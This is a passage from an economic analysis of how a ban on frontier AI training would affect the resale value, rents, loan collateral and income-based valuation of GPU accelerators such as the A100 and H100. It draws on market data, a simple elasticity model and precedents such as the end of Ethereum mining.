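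Suppose an A100 rents for a round $1 an hour and costs $0.50 an hour in cash to run. If it is always rented, it earns $4,380 a year after those costs and pays back a $1,900 purchase in about five months. Such a bargain should not last long, so the calculation probably leaves something out.

The largest omission is probably the version of the card. The $1,900 chip has 40 gigabytes of memory. Cao and colleagues give a price of $5,800, about three times as much, for a used A100 with 80 gigabytes, which a customer running large models would much rather rent. At that price, the payback period is 16 months.

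The calculation also assumes that the chip is never idle. If customers rent it only 60% of the time and its cash cost stays the same, it earns $876 a year, and even the $1,900 card takes more than two years to pay for itself.

A customer who rents a GPU also pays for the server, the network, the building and the staff. In the DumpsterCluster, the GPUs account for only $7,680 of the $22,000 total, so each $60 chip needs another $112 of equipment to run. The buyer also needs a place with enough power. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, argue that a powered, cooled and connected hall is scarcer than the chips inside it. An owner who removes a rack gives up the income from that position, so most owners leave the rack in place and look for another customer. If that is right, the chips that reach eBay are mainly those whose owners have something better to put in the same space,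 and eBay prices understate the value of chips still in service.

Fear of breakdowns is a weaker explanation for the discount. Used chips usually come without a manufacturer's warranty, but only one of the DumpsterCluster's 128 GPUs failed permanently during the year. The team had tested its chips and rejected the bad ones first, as a careful buyer would. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from the Delta cluster at NCSA, an American supercomputing center, where operators replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. Failure rates that low would justify only a modest discount.

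The loss of software support is more serious, though so far it affects the V100 but not the A100. Zeoli notes that in August 2025 Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from CUDA, the software used to program its GPUs. Cao and colleagues had to write their own program to serve large models efficiently on V100s, and few buyers could do the same.

Electricity per token also costs more on the V100 than on newer chips. In the team's tests with a 70-billion-parameter model and Chinese power prices, electricity cost $0.07 per million tokens on V100s, $0.0041 on A100s and $0.0022 on H100s. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the V100 cost only about two and a half times as much to run as the H100. An older chip may therefore still be worth having for some permitted uses, even if it is nearly worthless for others.

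Thin trading probably accounts for much of what remains. Most large sales are private, and public quotes for the same chip differ widely.

### Prices for the H100 and newer chips

The table below compares quotes from several kinds of seller. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) is a trade company's account of the broker market and does not separate the two versions of the A100. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, an undated page from a trading platform, does not specify whether its prices are for new or used chips.

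| Chip | Price per GPU | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 40GB | $1,900 | March 2026 | Cao and colleagues |
| A100, either version | $2,800–4,500 | April 2026 | Standard Mobile Company |
| A100 80GB | $5,800 | March 2026 | Cao and colleagues |
| A100 80GB | $9,490 | undated | Stoa |
| H100 | $18,500 | March 2026 | Cao and colleagues |
| H100 | $25,860 | undated | Stoa |
| H200 | $33,850 | undated | Stoa |
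| B200 | $43,860 | undated | Stoa |

The H100's resale price of $18,500 in March 2026 bears on the dispute over depreciation. Cao and colleagues put the chip's 2024 list price at about $32,000. A chip bought at that price in mid-2023 would have had a book value in March 2026 of about $17,300 under six-year straight-line depreciation, $14,400 under five-year and $2,700 under three-year, all below the resale price. This is only one price, from a month when rents were recovering, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that these chips are worthless after three years.

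Silicon Data, a GPU price-data company, reported in September 2026 that used B200s were selling for 158% of their launch price about a year after shipping began, according to 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%* (2026). It also found that resale prices for A100s and H100s were well above the values that three-year or five-year straight-line depreciation would give.

These figures warrant caution. Counted from the A100's launch in 2020, both schedules reached zero by 2025, so any resale price would exceed them. Silicon Data's founder, Carmen Li, also runs Compute Exchange, which benefits if people believe used GPUs hold their value. The article is unreliable on rents, describing a rise from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80 as an increase of 50 to 80%. A used B200 could well have sold for more than a new one during a shortage, since the buyer would not have had to wait for delivery, but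 that premium would disappear once new chips were easy to get.

TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's AI chips carry "the lowest" risk* reports that Elon Musk has gone further and argued that H100s are worth more now than when they came out. Neither H100 price in the table supports this. He also says older chips have better performance per watt in inference, but in the DumpsterCluster tests each older generation cost more to power for the same output.

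### Selling thousands at once

All these prices are for sales in a working market. After a ban, many owners might want to sell in the same month, and the usual buyers would need less hardware. The example below starts from the March price for an H100 and applies invented deductions.

| | Orderly sale | Forced sale |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted price | $18,500 | $18,500 |
| Discount for quantity and speed | 25% | 50% |
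| Price the buyer pays | $13,875 | $9,250 |
| Broker's commission at 5% | $694 | $463 |
| Removal, testing and shipping | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Owner receives | about $12,200 | about $7,800 |

The discount is the hardest part to estimate, because the used market has never handled sales on this scale. Standard Mobile Company roughly estimates that upgrades in 2025 and 2026 would displace GPUs worth $4.2 billion at second-hand prices. The servers and networking equipment in Amazon's accounts alone originally cost $172.5 billion. Resale value and original cost aren't directly comparable, but if the large cloud companies sold even a small part of their fleets, the sales could exceed everything brokers have handled so far.

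Newer hardware may be harder to resell. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled rack, and many older data centers lack the cooling or power for it. A seller can't easily split the rack into eight-GPU servers for smaller buyers, so the likely buyers are the same large companies that would be selling. An H100 server is less powerful, but many more buyers could install one.

#### Borders and treaty rules

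Under export controls, the price of an accelerator can already depend heavily on the buyer's location. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. If such a server holds eight GPUs, that is about $10,000 each, well above American prices that spring. An American owner could not legally collect the difference. Export controls raise prices in the restricted country and leave sellers outside it with fewer buyers.

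The MIRI draft's transfer rules would create a similar border around its coalition. Its limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities would also restrict how many chips small buyers could purchase. At 16-bit precision, the limit is about 50 A100s or 126 V100s, so the DumpsterCluster, with 128 V100s, would be just over it. Small buyers could take some old chips in lots of a few dozen, but selling a cluster of 10,000 A100s this way would require about 200 such buyers.

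Resale prices would get some support from memory, which was scarce and expensive in 2026. Dismantlers would pay more for old servers if inspectors allowed them to salvage it. A cap on chip production would support prices more, because companies expanding their inference business would have to buy used hardware. Without a cap, used chips would compete with new ones that Nvidia could no longer sell for training.

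#### Loans that forbid a sale

Many owners could not legally sell their GPU servers without repaying their loans or getting their lenders' consent. Cape Fear Advisors found that the credit agreements of three neoclouds, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, exclude GPU servers from every exception that lets a borrower sell assets in the ordinary course of business.

The need for lenders' consent might slow a rush to sell after a ban. A lender that refused consent would be betting that the chips would earn more in place than if sold, and it would often be right, because cash costs are far below rents. But if many borrowers defaulted together, the lenders would become the sellers, and they would probably be in more of a hurry than the borrowers.

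### What the loans assume

Loans against accelerators commonly require repayment over three to five years. Lenders want their money back well before the collateral becomes worthless, so the loan term is a cautious lower limit on the chips' useful life.

Suppose a lender advances $30,000 against a $40,000 H100 system and the borrower repays it evenly over four years. After two years, the borrower still owes $15,000. Six-year straight-line depreciation would value the system at $26,700, well over the amount owed. In the forced sale above, the chip brings in $7,800, so the server would have to sell for another $7,200 to cover the debt. A lender who agreed to this loan would be relying mainly on something other than resale for repayment.

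Lenders rely on the customer's contract. Cape Fear Advisors found that the amount the three neoclouds can borrow depends on contracted revenue and on how comfortably that revenue covers the debt payments. It also reports that CoreWeave's lenders negotiated six-year straight-line depreciation for GPUs with no salvage value, the same schedule CoreWeave uses in its accounts. This is some evidence that professional lenders can accept a six-year schedule, but weak evidence of what a four-year-old chip would sell for, because the size of the loan doesn't depend on that price.

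When loans are backed by contracts, lenders depend on the customers to pay. Microsoft supplied about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. CoreWeave's largest customer, which its filings no longer name, supplied 40% in the first half of 2026. Microsoft also builds its own data centers, so it will not renew at a price above what it would cost to produce the same computing itself. Under a ban, two loans on identical chips could have very different prospects, depending on whether the contracts still required customers who had rented clusters for training to pay for them.

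#### CoreWeave's renewals

CoreWeave offers the best evidence that there are second customers for old chips. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the company has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said in August 2026 that prices for older chips were the same as or higher than they had been years earlier.

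The contract shows that somebody expects to use A100s in 2029. It is weaker evidence of their value, because the report gives neither the rent nor the number of chips, and CoreWeave may have installed them well after 2020.

Intrator also said in late 2025 that a batch of H100s had come off contract and been rebooked immediately at 95% of the original price. That is surprising, because one-year rents had fallen by more than 40% since early 2023. If the new customer paid the going rate of about $1.70 an hour, the original customer had been paying only about $1.79, which a large customer might have negotiated in return for a long commitment. The batch's rent could therefore have fallen by only 5% even though market rents fell much further.

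### Who guarantees the residual value

Some lenders will take the risk of a low resale price only if another company shares it. Under a residual value guarantee, that company promises to pay the difference if an asset is worth less than an agreed amount on a set date. Meta gave such a guarantee in 2025 when it financed its Hyperion data center campus in Louisiana through a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. Meta can leave its lease early, but may then owe the venture a capped payment if the campus is worth less than the agreed amount. The guarantee covers buildings and power equipment, which last much longer than chips.

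In August 2026, Nvidia announced a $500 billion plan with Blackstone, Apollo, KKR and other investors for loans secured by its chips. Nvidia hoped to create a market like the one for leased aircraft, which lenders finance readily because another airline will usually take a returned plane. In some deals, Nvidia would guarantee up to 25% of the chips' residual value.

Banks and investors wanted more security, and the disagreement became public on October 1 in Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), which Gulf Times (2026) also carried. Three banking sources outside the original group of financiers said Nvidia might have to guarantee every deal, or find customers with strong credit ratings whose payments would cover the debt. They did not consider the chips comparable to aircraft. A portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management called Wall Street "much more conservative"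 than Nvidia, which says its most specialized chips can earn revenue for a decade.

Nvidia replied that its chips are durable and can move between customers, and that its financing partners assess each deal independently. Later that month Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told Yahoo Finance that the chips stay productive for at least eight years and that lending against them carries "the lowest" risk of any asset, according to TechSpot. Huang had an interest in cheap loans for Nvidia's customers, and the banks had an interest in a guarantee, which costs them nothing.

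Both sides could also agree on a chip's expected value and still disagree about the loan. Suppose a chip has an 80% chance of being worth $16,000 when the loan ends and a 20% chance of being worth $2,000. Its expected value is $13,200. An investor who owns the chip can accept that risk, because the good outcome makes up for the bad one. A lender collects the same interest however well the chip does, and may lend little more than the $2,000 it can be sure of. The banks' demands are therefore evidence of how far they think resale prices could fall, and a training ban is one possible cause of such a fall.

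#### Nvidia's $105 billion commitment

Nvidia's largest guarantee so far supports a campus that OpenAI is developing in Ohio. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) puts the guarantee at $105 billion and reports that OpenAI promised in return to use only Nvidia equipment there. In November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way.

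*NVIDIA, the Circle at Rest* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a $105 billion commitment, apparently the same one, as residual value guarantees that end when the company they support gets a credit rating. If so, Nvidia is making up for the borrower's lack of a rating at least as much as for doubts about the chips, and a ban could come after the guarantees end, leaving lenders with only OpenAI's promise and the hardware.

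Nvidia earned $64.9 billion in its third quarter, so in normal times it could cover the whole $105 billion with less than five months' profit. But a training ban would weaken even a guarantee still in force, because it would reduce Nvidia's sales of new chips while lowering the value of old ones. A lender worried about a ban would be safer with a guarantor whose income did not depend on AI hardware.

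## How far rents could fall when training demand stops

Owners of accelerators that lost their training work would compete for inference customers. Rents would fall until those customers used the extra capacity or owners switched some of it off. How far rents fell would depend mainly on how much computing capacity the ban released and how much more inference people would buy at lower prices. There is decent evidence on the amount of capacity, but very little on how buyers would respond.

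### How much computing goes to training

AI companies usually divide their computing between research and development (R&D) and inference. R&D includes the final training runs for released models, training runs for models that are never released, experiments, and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by an existing model).

| Company and period | R&D computing | Inference computing | R&D share |
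|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | no figure | no figure | roughly half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Most of these figures come from the research group Epoch AI. The 2025 split for OpenAI is in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The Anthropic figures are based on press reports, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese developers that published their spending when they went public. Their R&D shares are very high because they had few paying customers, and their budgets are too small to affect the world total.

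OpenAI's audited accounts point to a somewhat higher share for 2025. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for R&D and $6.0 billion for serving customers, so R&D was 64% of the combined amount. But OpenAI also rented computing capacity from Oracle, CoreWeave and others, and may have split that capacity differently between R&D and serving customers.

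Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October 2026 does not show how this year's computing spending divides between training and serving customers. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion in its profile *Anthropic*, and notes that this covers more than serving customers. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) criticize the company for leaving out how many tokens it processed and what each one cost.

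The totals allow a rough check on R&D's share of computing spending. In 2025, inference cost Anthropic about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, inference would have cost $10.2 billion on third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than the company spent on all its computing, so inference costs must have fallen relative to revenue. If inference cost 30 to 40 cents per dollar of revenue, R&D took 31% to 48% of computing spending. R&D's share at the leading companies has probably fallen since 2024 as their sales have grown.

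#### From the leading companies to the whole market

Epoch AI thinks five leading AI companies were probably using less than half of the world's AI hardware in December 2025. Its median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier lab and SpaceX's AI division add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that 16 million were operating worldwide if new chips take one quarter to install, and 12 million if they take two, so the five companies' share was 38% or 51%. Smaller developers, open-weight models, and recommendation systems such as the one behind Instagram's feed account for much of the rest.

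If the five companies spend 50 to 60% of their computing on R&D, that work takes up 19 to 31% of world capacity. Training by other companies would add to that share. A reasonable estimate is that a ban ending all frontier R&D in late 2025 would idle 20 to 30% of world capacity.

The share could be higher for a later ban. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that OpenAI's spending is tripling annually, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, the top two companies double their share of the world's computing in two and a half years. If the top five came to use three-quarters of all capacity and still devoted just over half of that to R&D, a ban could release 40% of the total.

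### What a ban would reach

The final training runs that a legal ceiling targets most directly use a small part of R&D computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D computing budget in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. If 10% is typical of the five leading companies, their final runs used about 2% of the world's AI computing.

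These percentages measure spending, and Denain and Wu caution that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Spending is still the better measure for estimating rents, because a chip sitting idle between experiments is unavailable to anyone else, and a ban would release all of its hours, including the idle ones.

The other 90% of R&D is harder to classify. Many experiments are small enough to stay legal under the MIRI draft. Denain and Wu's cost formula divides a run's FLOP by the speed a chip actually achieves, then multiplies the resulting hours by the hourly rent. On chips that run at a quarter of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $22,000, and the largest legal run, of 10^24 FLOP, costs about $2.2 million. OpenAI would have needed some 2,200 of the largest runs, or six a day, to use up its 2024 R&D budget, and inspectors would have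 had to approve each one in writing.

Companies would also have less reason to experiment. Much of this work tests ideas before a large training run, and a company that could never start the run would not pay for all the tests. They would need less synthetic data too, since it is mostly used for training, although the law would still allow the inference that generates it. Some research would continue because a company limited to 10^24 FLOP would want the best model it could train within the limit, though the MIRI draft's list of approved techniques would restrict even that research.

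A ban could therefore release from 2% to around 30% of capacity, with the low figure applying if companies kept experimenting as before. The upper part of the range seems more likely if investors expected the ban to last. During a short pause, companies might keep their researchers and chips busy preparing for the restart.

### A model of the new rent

The *price elasticity of demand*, e, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. A small price cut raises purchases by about twice the percentage of the cut if e is 2, and by about half the percentage of the cut if e is 0.5.

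Suppose total capacity is K, owners rent out all of it, and banned training uses a share f. Permitted uses, which are treated here as inference, therefore take up (1 − f)K at the old rent p₀. With constant elasticity, the quantity that customers want at any rent p is A · p^(−e), where A is a constant that reflects the size of the market. Before the ban:

(1 − f)K = A · p₀^(−e)

After the ban, inference has to fill all of K, so the new rent p₁ satisfies:

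K = A · p₁^(−e)

Dividing one equation by the other removes K and A and leaves the new rent as a fraction of the old one:

p₁ / p₀ = (1 − f)^(1/e)

| Share released (f) | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

When e is 1, customers spend the same total on inference at any price, so owners lose exactly what the AI companies used to pay them for training. When e is 2 and the ban releases 40% of capacity, inference spending rises by 29%, which makes up for part of the lost training revenue. When e is 0.5, the price falls so far that owners earn less from inference than before, even though they supply more of it.

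The model assumes that every chip can move to inference at no cost, that the amount of hardware stays the same, and that all rents adjust together. It also sets no lower limit on rents, but an owner would switch a chip off if its rent fell below its cash cost. With a cash cost of $0.50 an hour, an H100 renting for $2.74 would stay on in every case in the table, while an older chip renting for $1 would be switched off if rents fell by more than half. Rents for newer chips would fall somewhat less if older ones were switched off.

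#### Short-term rents would fall first

Much of the capacity is under contract, so rents would not all adjust together. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that leases aircraft, because it typically contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead and pays whether or not it fills the capacity. An airline sells empty seats cheaply, and an AI company would have the same reason to sublet idle accelerators, since it has to pay for them anyway.

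Anthropic also spent $5 billion, about half of its computing bill, on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those of its long-term contracts. A company that suddenly needed less capacity would let its short-term rentals lapse first, so in the weeks after a ban, short-term rents could fall further than the model predicts for the whole market. Contract rents would fall later, as agreements ended.

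### What is known about the elasticity

Nobody has measured how demand for inference computing responds to accelerator rents. The closest estimate is of how demand for tokens responds to their price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, finds a short-run elasticity just above 1, using data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

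The elasticity with respect to rents may be lower, because computing is only part of what customers pay for. Anthropic's inference computing cost about 60% of its revenue in 2025. If it passed on a 10% fall in rents dollar for dollar, its prices would fall by 6%. With a token elasticity of 1.1, usage would rise by 6.6%, so e would be about 0.7. If computing were only 40% of the price, e would be about 0.4. For a customer who runs an open-weight model on rented chips, computing is nearly the whole cost, so e would stay close to 1.1.

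Any estimate of how much demand responds to price may also be too high if it is based on a single model's price. Some of the customers gained from a price cut come from rival models, and a fall in everyone's costs would not bring them in. But people need time to build products around cheap computing, so demand should respond more over two years than over two months.

#### Why market prices do not reveal it

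Recent rents alone can't be used to estimate the elasticity, e, because demand changed along with supply. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. The midpoint of one-year H100 rents fell 11%, from $2.00 at the end of 2024 to $1.78 in January 2026. If demand had stayed the same, e would be above 9, and a training ban would hardly affect rents.

But demand did not stay the same, because better models attracted far more users. In 2026, supply and rents rose together, so the same calculation would imply that people buy more when prices go up. Newer chips also do more per dollar, so the price of computing fell by more than H100 rents did.

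Ornn calls today's heavy workloads price-elastic but gives no estimate of the elasticity, and one can't be derived from its data. Between March and September 2026, the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90% while the number listed grew by 13%, so customers were using about 37% more of them. A100 spot rents rose by 20% over the same period. These figures show that there can be plenty of demand for old chips in a growing market, but not how far rents would have to fall to keep those chips in use if the market shrank. Ornn's examples of work that tolerates slower hardware include reinforcement learning, a training method that a ban could restrict.

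Anthropic's price cuts are no more informative. According to Sacra, the company estimates that the cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Total revenue still rose by 47%, but Anthropic has not published how much of the growth came from lower prices.

An elasticity between 0.5 and 1 seems the most defensible assumption for the first year after a ban. If a ban released 20 to 30% of capacity and nothing else changed, rents would fall to between 49% and 80% of their previous level.

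### Changes the model leaves out

Several other things would change, and some could matter more than the released training capacity. Two extra terms can represent most of them. Let g be the demand for inference after the ban as a multiple of demand before it, measured at the same rent. Let s be usable capacity after the ban as a multiple of capacity before it. The new rent is then:

p₁ / p₀ = (g(1 − f) / s)^(1/e)

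The examples below use f = 0.25 and e = 1. With these values, the simple model puts the new rent at 75% of the old one.

#### Interest in models that no longer improve

A ban might reduce demand by ending the improvements that bring in new users. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old. Read literally, this suggests that sales would collapse within a year of the last release.

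That reading is probably too pessimistic. Customers move to each new model because it is better than the last, and under a ban they would have nothing newer to move to. A programmer who finds a model useful in June will probably still find it useful the following June. The figure is better evidence about growth than about whether existing customers would stay. If new abilities attract most new customers, g could stop rising soon after a ban, and some experimental users might leave. If g fell to 0.8, the rent would be 0.60 times its old level.

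There are also reasons to expect more inference. If models stopped improving, AI companies would compete mainly on price, and lower token prices would raise usage. They could afford to cut prices because they would spend much less on R&D. OpenAI lost $20.9 billion from operations in 2025 and spent $19.2 billion on R&D, according to Zitron. Without that spending, it would have lost about $1.7 billion. Investors might stop funding free services once they no longer hoped for a much better model, but OpenAI's losses came mostly from developing models.

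#### New chips and obsolescence

The supply of new hardware could easily affect rents more than the ban itself. If the world's stock of AI computing tripled in the year after a ban, as it did in 2025, inference demand would have to quadruple to keep rents where they were. If production stopped completely, inference demand would have to grow by only a third.

The MIRI draft treaty lets chip production continue under monitoring, possibly with a cap. A stricter treaty could ban new AI chips altogether if governments were unable to prevent smuggling. Without a cap, manufacturers would presumably cut production once prices fell, but probably not at once, because customers have already committed to buy a great deal of capacity. Anthropic alone owed $69.8 billion for computing over the 12 months from September 30, 2026, according to Sacra.

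Restrictions on chip design would also support rents for existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that alone set the rent of an old chip, the rent would fall by 23% a year. A freeze on better chips would prevent this decline, and after about 13 months the avoided decline would offset the 25% loss from the ban.

H100 rents have not followed such a steady path, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect. Ornn's published estimates of future prices put the H100's average rent in the fourth and fifth years from now at 47% of the current one-month price, which suggests that the market expects a large decline. These are analysts' estimates that nobody has to trade at, and they reflect expected changes in demand as well as obsolescence. Still, an owner who thought a treaty would stop chip development should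 expect the rent to hold up better than Ornn's estimates imply.

#### Limits on monitored sites

A ban that allowed inference only at approved sites could raise rents. Suppose sites with a third of the world's capacity had to switch off because inspectors had not yet approved them. With s at 0.67, the remaining owners could charge 1.13 times the old rent, even though training had stopped. The owners of the closed sites would earn nothing. An average across all hardware would be misleading, because the ban would have moved income from one group of owners to another.

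Restrictions on customers would have the opposite effect. A treaty might bar non-member countries from renting chips in member countries or using AI models that run there. If non-members accounted for 10% of inference demand, g would be 0.9 and the rent would fall to 0.68 times its old level.

#### A joint project as the main buyer

An international project of the kind Forethought describes could rent back some of the released chips. If it took a share j of all capacity, inference would only have to fill the rest:

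p₁ / p₀ = ((1 − f) / (1 − j))^(1/e)

If j equals f, rents stay the same. The project's needs are very uncertain. OpenAI used about 11% of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025. If half of that went to R&D, and a tenth of the R&D share went to final training runs, those runs took up about 0.5% of the world total. Forethought imagines training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which would take roughly 2 to 5% of world capacity. Scaling up experiments to match would multiply that by ten. But a single project could avoid much of the duplication between rival companies, so it might need far fewer experiments.

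A dominant buyer would also have a reason to rent less than it wanted, because renting more would raise the price of everything it rented. If the project took 10% of capacity, the rent would be 0.83 times its old level, and the project would pay 8.3% of what the whole market used to pay. If it took 25%, the rent would return to its old level, and the project would pay 25% of the old market total. The additional 15% of capacity would therefore cost 16.7% of that total, or 1.11 times the old rent per chip.

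The project could not push rents below what inference customers would pay, since owners could rent to those customers instead. It would have more power over the price of equipment that inference hardly needs, such as the fast networks in large training clusters. It might be the only lawful buyer for that equipment, and could offer little more than scrap value unless several owners had something it urgently needed.

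### Four earlier shocks

No government has stopped frontier training, but owners of computing hardware have lost a major use or market for it before. The first two examples below involve cryptocurrency mining, in which machines earn newly issued coins by performing calculations. A miner's daily income per unit of computing speed closely resembles an accelerator's rent.

| Shock | Measure | Before | After | Change |
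|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of Ethereum mining, September 2022 | Daily income per megahash per second | 2.4 cents | about 0.25 cents | down 90% |
| China's bitcoin-mining ban, 2021 | Dollar income of a machine still running | 100 (index) | 115 | up 15% |
| China's underused data centers, to early 2025 | Monthly rent of a server with eight H100s | 180,000 yuan | 75,000 yuan | down 58% |
| US license rule for the H20, April 2025 | Nvidia's quarterly H20 sales to China | $4.6 billion | none | down 100% |

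#### The end of Ethereum mining

Until September 15, 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid people, called miners, to run its network on graphics cards. In the final days, it issued about 13,000 coins a day to miners, worth roughly $21 million. Ethereum then switched to a system that needs no mining, which immediately ended the cards' main source of income.

The best alternative was Ethereum Classic, a much smaller currency that issued coins worth about $0.5 million a day. It paid the same total however many cards mined it, so the elasticity was exactly 1. The model predicts that income would have fallen by about 98% if every card had moved there. It fell by only about 90% because owners switched off most of the cards once they no longer earned enough to cover their electricity.

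The Ethereum example supports the model's logic and shows how cash costs limit a fall. A training ban would have a much smaller effect, because the market for mining other coins was tiny compared with Ethereum, while inference already uses at least as much of the world's AI computing as frontier R&D does. Miners also knew about the change long in advance, and graphics card prices had fallen for months before it happened.

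#### China's ban on bitcoin mining

In May and June 2021, Chinese authorities closed the bitcoin mines that supplied nearly half of the world's mining capacity. The bitcoin network still issued about 900 coins a day, so miners elsewhere shared the income of those who had left. Between mid-May and mid-July, the network's *difficulty*, which sets how much calculation a coin requires, fell by 45%, and a machine that kept running earned 83% more bitcoin. The price of bitcoin dropped from about $50,000 to $31,500 over the same weeks, so the machine's dollar income rose by only about 15%.

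When China shut down bitcoin mining in 2021, owners there had to switch their machines off, sell them or ship them abroad. So many machines were for sale that Bitmain, the largest manufacturer, suspended its own spot sales in June. By the end of the year, the Bitcoin network had recovered its lost capacity as machines restarted in other countries.

This mining ban took hardware out of use without reducing demand, so it is a better guide to what happens when unmonitored sites close than when training ends. It also shows how much a ban's effect depends on whether owners can move their hardware. Miners could ship their machines to Texas, whereas the MIRI draft's transfer rules would usually keep accelerators inside the coalition.

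#### China's underused AI data centers

The closest precedent is the glut of AI data centers in China. Local governments and inexperienced companies announced hundreds of them in 2023 and 2024, largely to rent out chips for training. Demand for training then weakened as many Chinese developers gave up building their own large models. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of the new capacity was unused. It also reported the server rents in the table, which come to about $4.25 per GPU-hour at the peak and $1.77 afterward.

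Part of the fall in Chinese rents came from a general decline in rents. The midpoint of one-year H100 rents in SemiAnalysis's survey fell by 35% between the second half of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025. If that represents the general decline, Chinese rents fell by roughly a further 36%. The model gives the same 36% fall for a ban that releases 20% of capacity, with an elasticity of 0.5. The comparison is loose, since the Chinese figure starts from a peak and China was still building data centers while demand weakened.

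The model does not explain why so much capacity stood empty while the rest still rented for well over its cash cost. Many of the sites were in remote regions with cheap power, far from users, which suited training better than chatbots that have to answer quickly. Some owners also lacked the skills to run inference services. A training ban would leave American owners with a similar problem wherever they had built for training alone, although the large cloud companies have far more customers and experience. In a market like this, the average rent overstates what owners earn because it leaves out the chips that nobody rents.

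#### Nvidia's H20 charge

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with US export rules and sold it mainly in China. On April 9, 2025, the US government told the company that it would need a license for those sales. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule took effect. It also took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for excess stock and purchase commitments, less than the $5.5 billion it had expected, because it was able to reuse some of the materials.

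In the following quarter, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge. The customer paid much more than Nvidia had written off on those chips. The charge reflected what Nvidia thought it could sell under the new rule, so it was a poor measure of the chips' value to other buyers.

The license rule closed one country to a seller's new chips while demand for AI chips was still growing elsewhere. A worldwide ban would leave no foreign market for training, so every owner that had lost its training work would be competing for the same inference customers.

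## Valuing a cluster by the income it may still earn

Once a valuer has an estimate of rents under a ban, the income method turns it into a value for the hardware. An accelerator's net income in year t is the rent less the cash cost, multiplied by the hours sold:

N_t = (r_t − c) × h

Its value today is the discounted total over the remaining years, plus what the owner can sell it for at the end, less the cost of converting it to permitted work:

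V = N₁/(1 + d) + N₂/(1 + d)² + … + N_n/(1 + d)^n + R/(1 + d)^n − K

Here r is the rent, c the cash cost per hour, h the hours sold in a year, d the discount rate, n the number of years left, R the residual value and K the conversion cost.

Suppose an H100 has a cash cost of $0.40 an hour and its owner rents it out for 6,132 hours a year, or 70% of the time. It has three years left and no residual value, conversion costs nothing, and the discount rate is 12%. A rent of $2.75 an hour is close to what neoclouds were getting in October 2026.

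| First-year rent | Value if the rent stays constant | Value if the rent falls 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.75 (no ban) | $34,600 | $26,000 |
| $1.375 (50% lower) | $14,400 | $10,100 |
| $0.55 (80% lower) | $2,200 | $900 |

Value falls faster than rent because the cash cost stays the same. Halving a constant rent lowers the chip's value by 58%, and cutting the rent by 80% lowers it by 94%. The 80% cut is a stress test, well beyond the 20 to 51% fall in rent that seems most defensible for the first year of a ban.

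After three and a half years on a six-year depreciation schedule, the H100 would have a book value of $16,700. If rents would otherwise stay constant, a ban that cut them by about 44% would bring the H100's income value down to its book value. If rents would otherwise fall by 25% a year, a 29% cut would be enough.

### Choosing the other inputs

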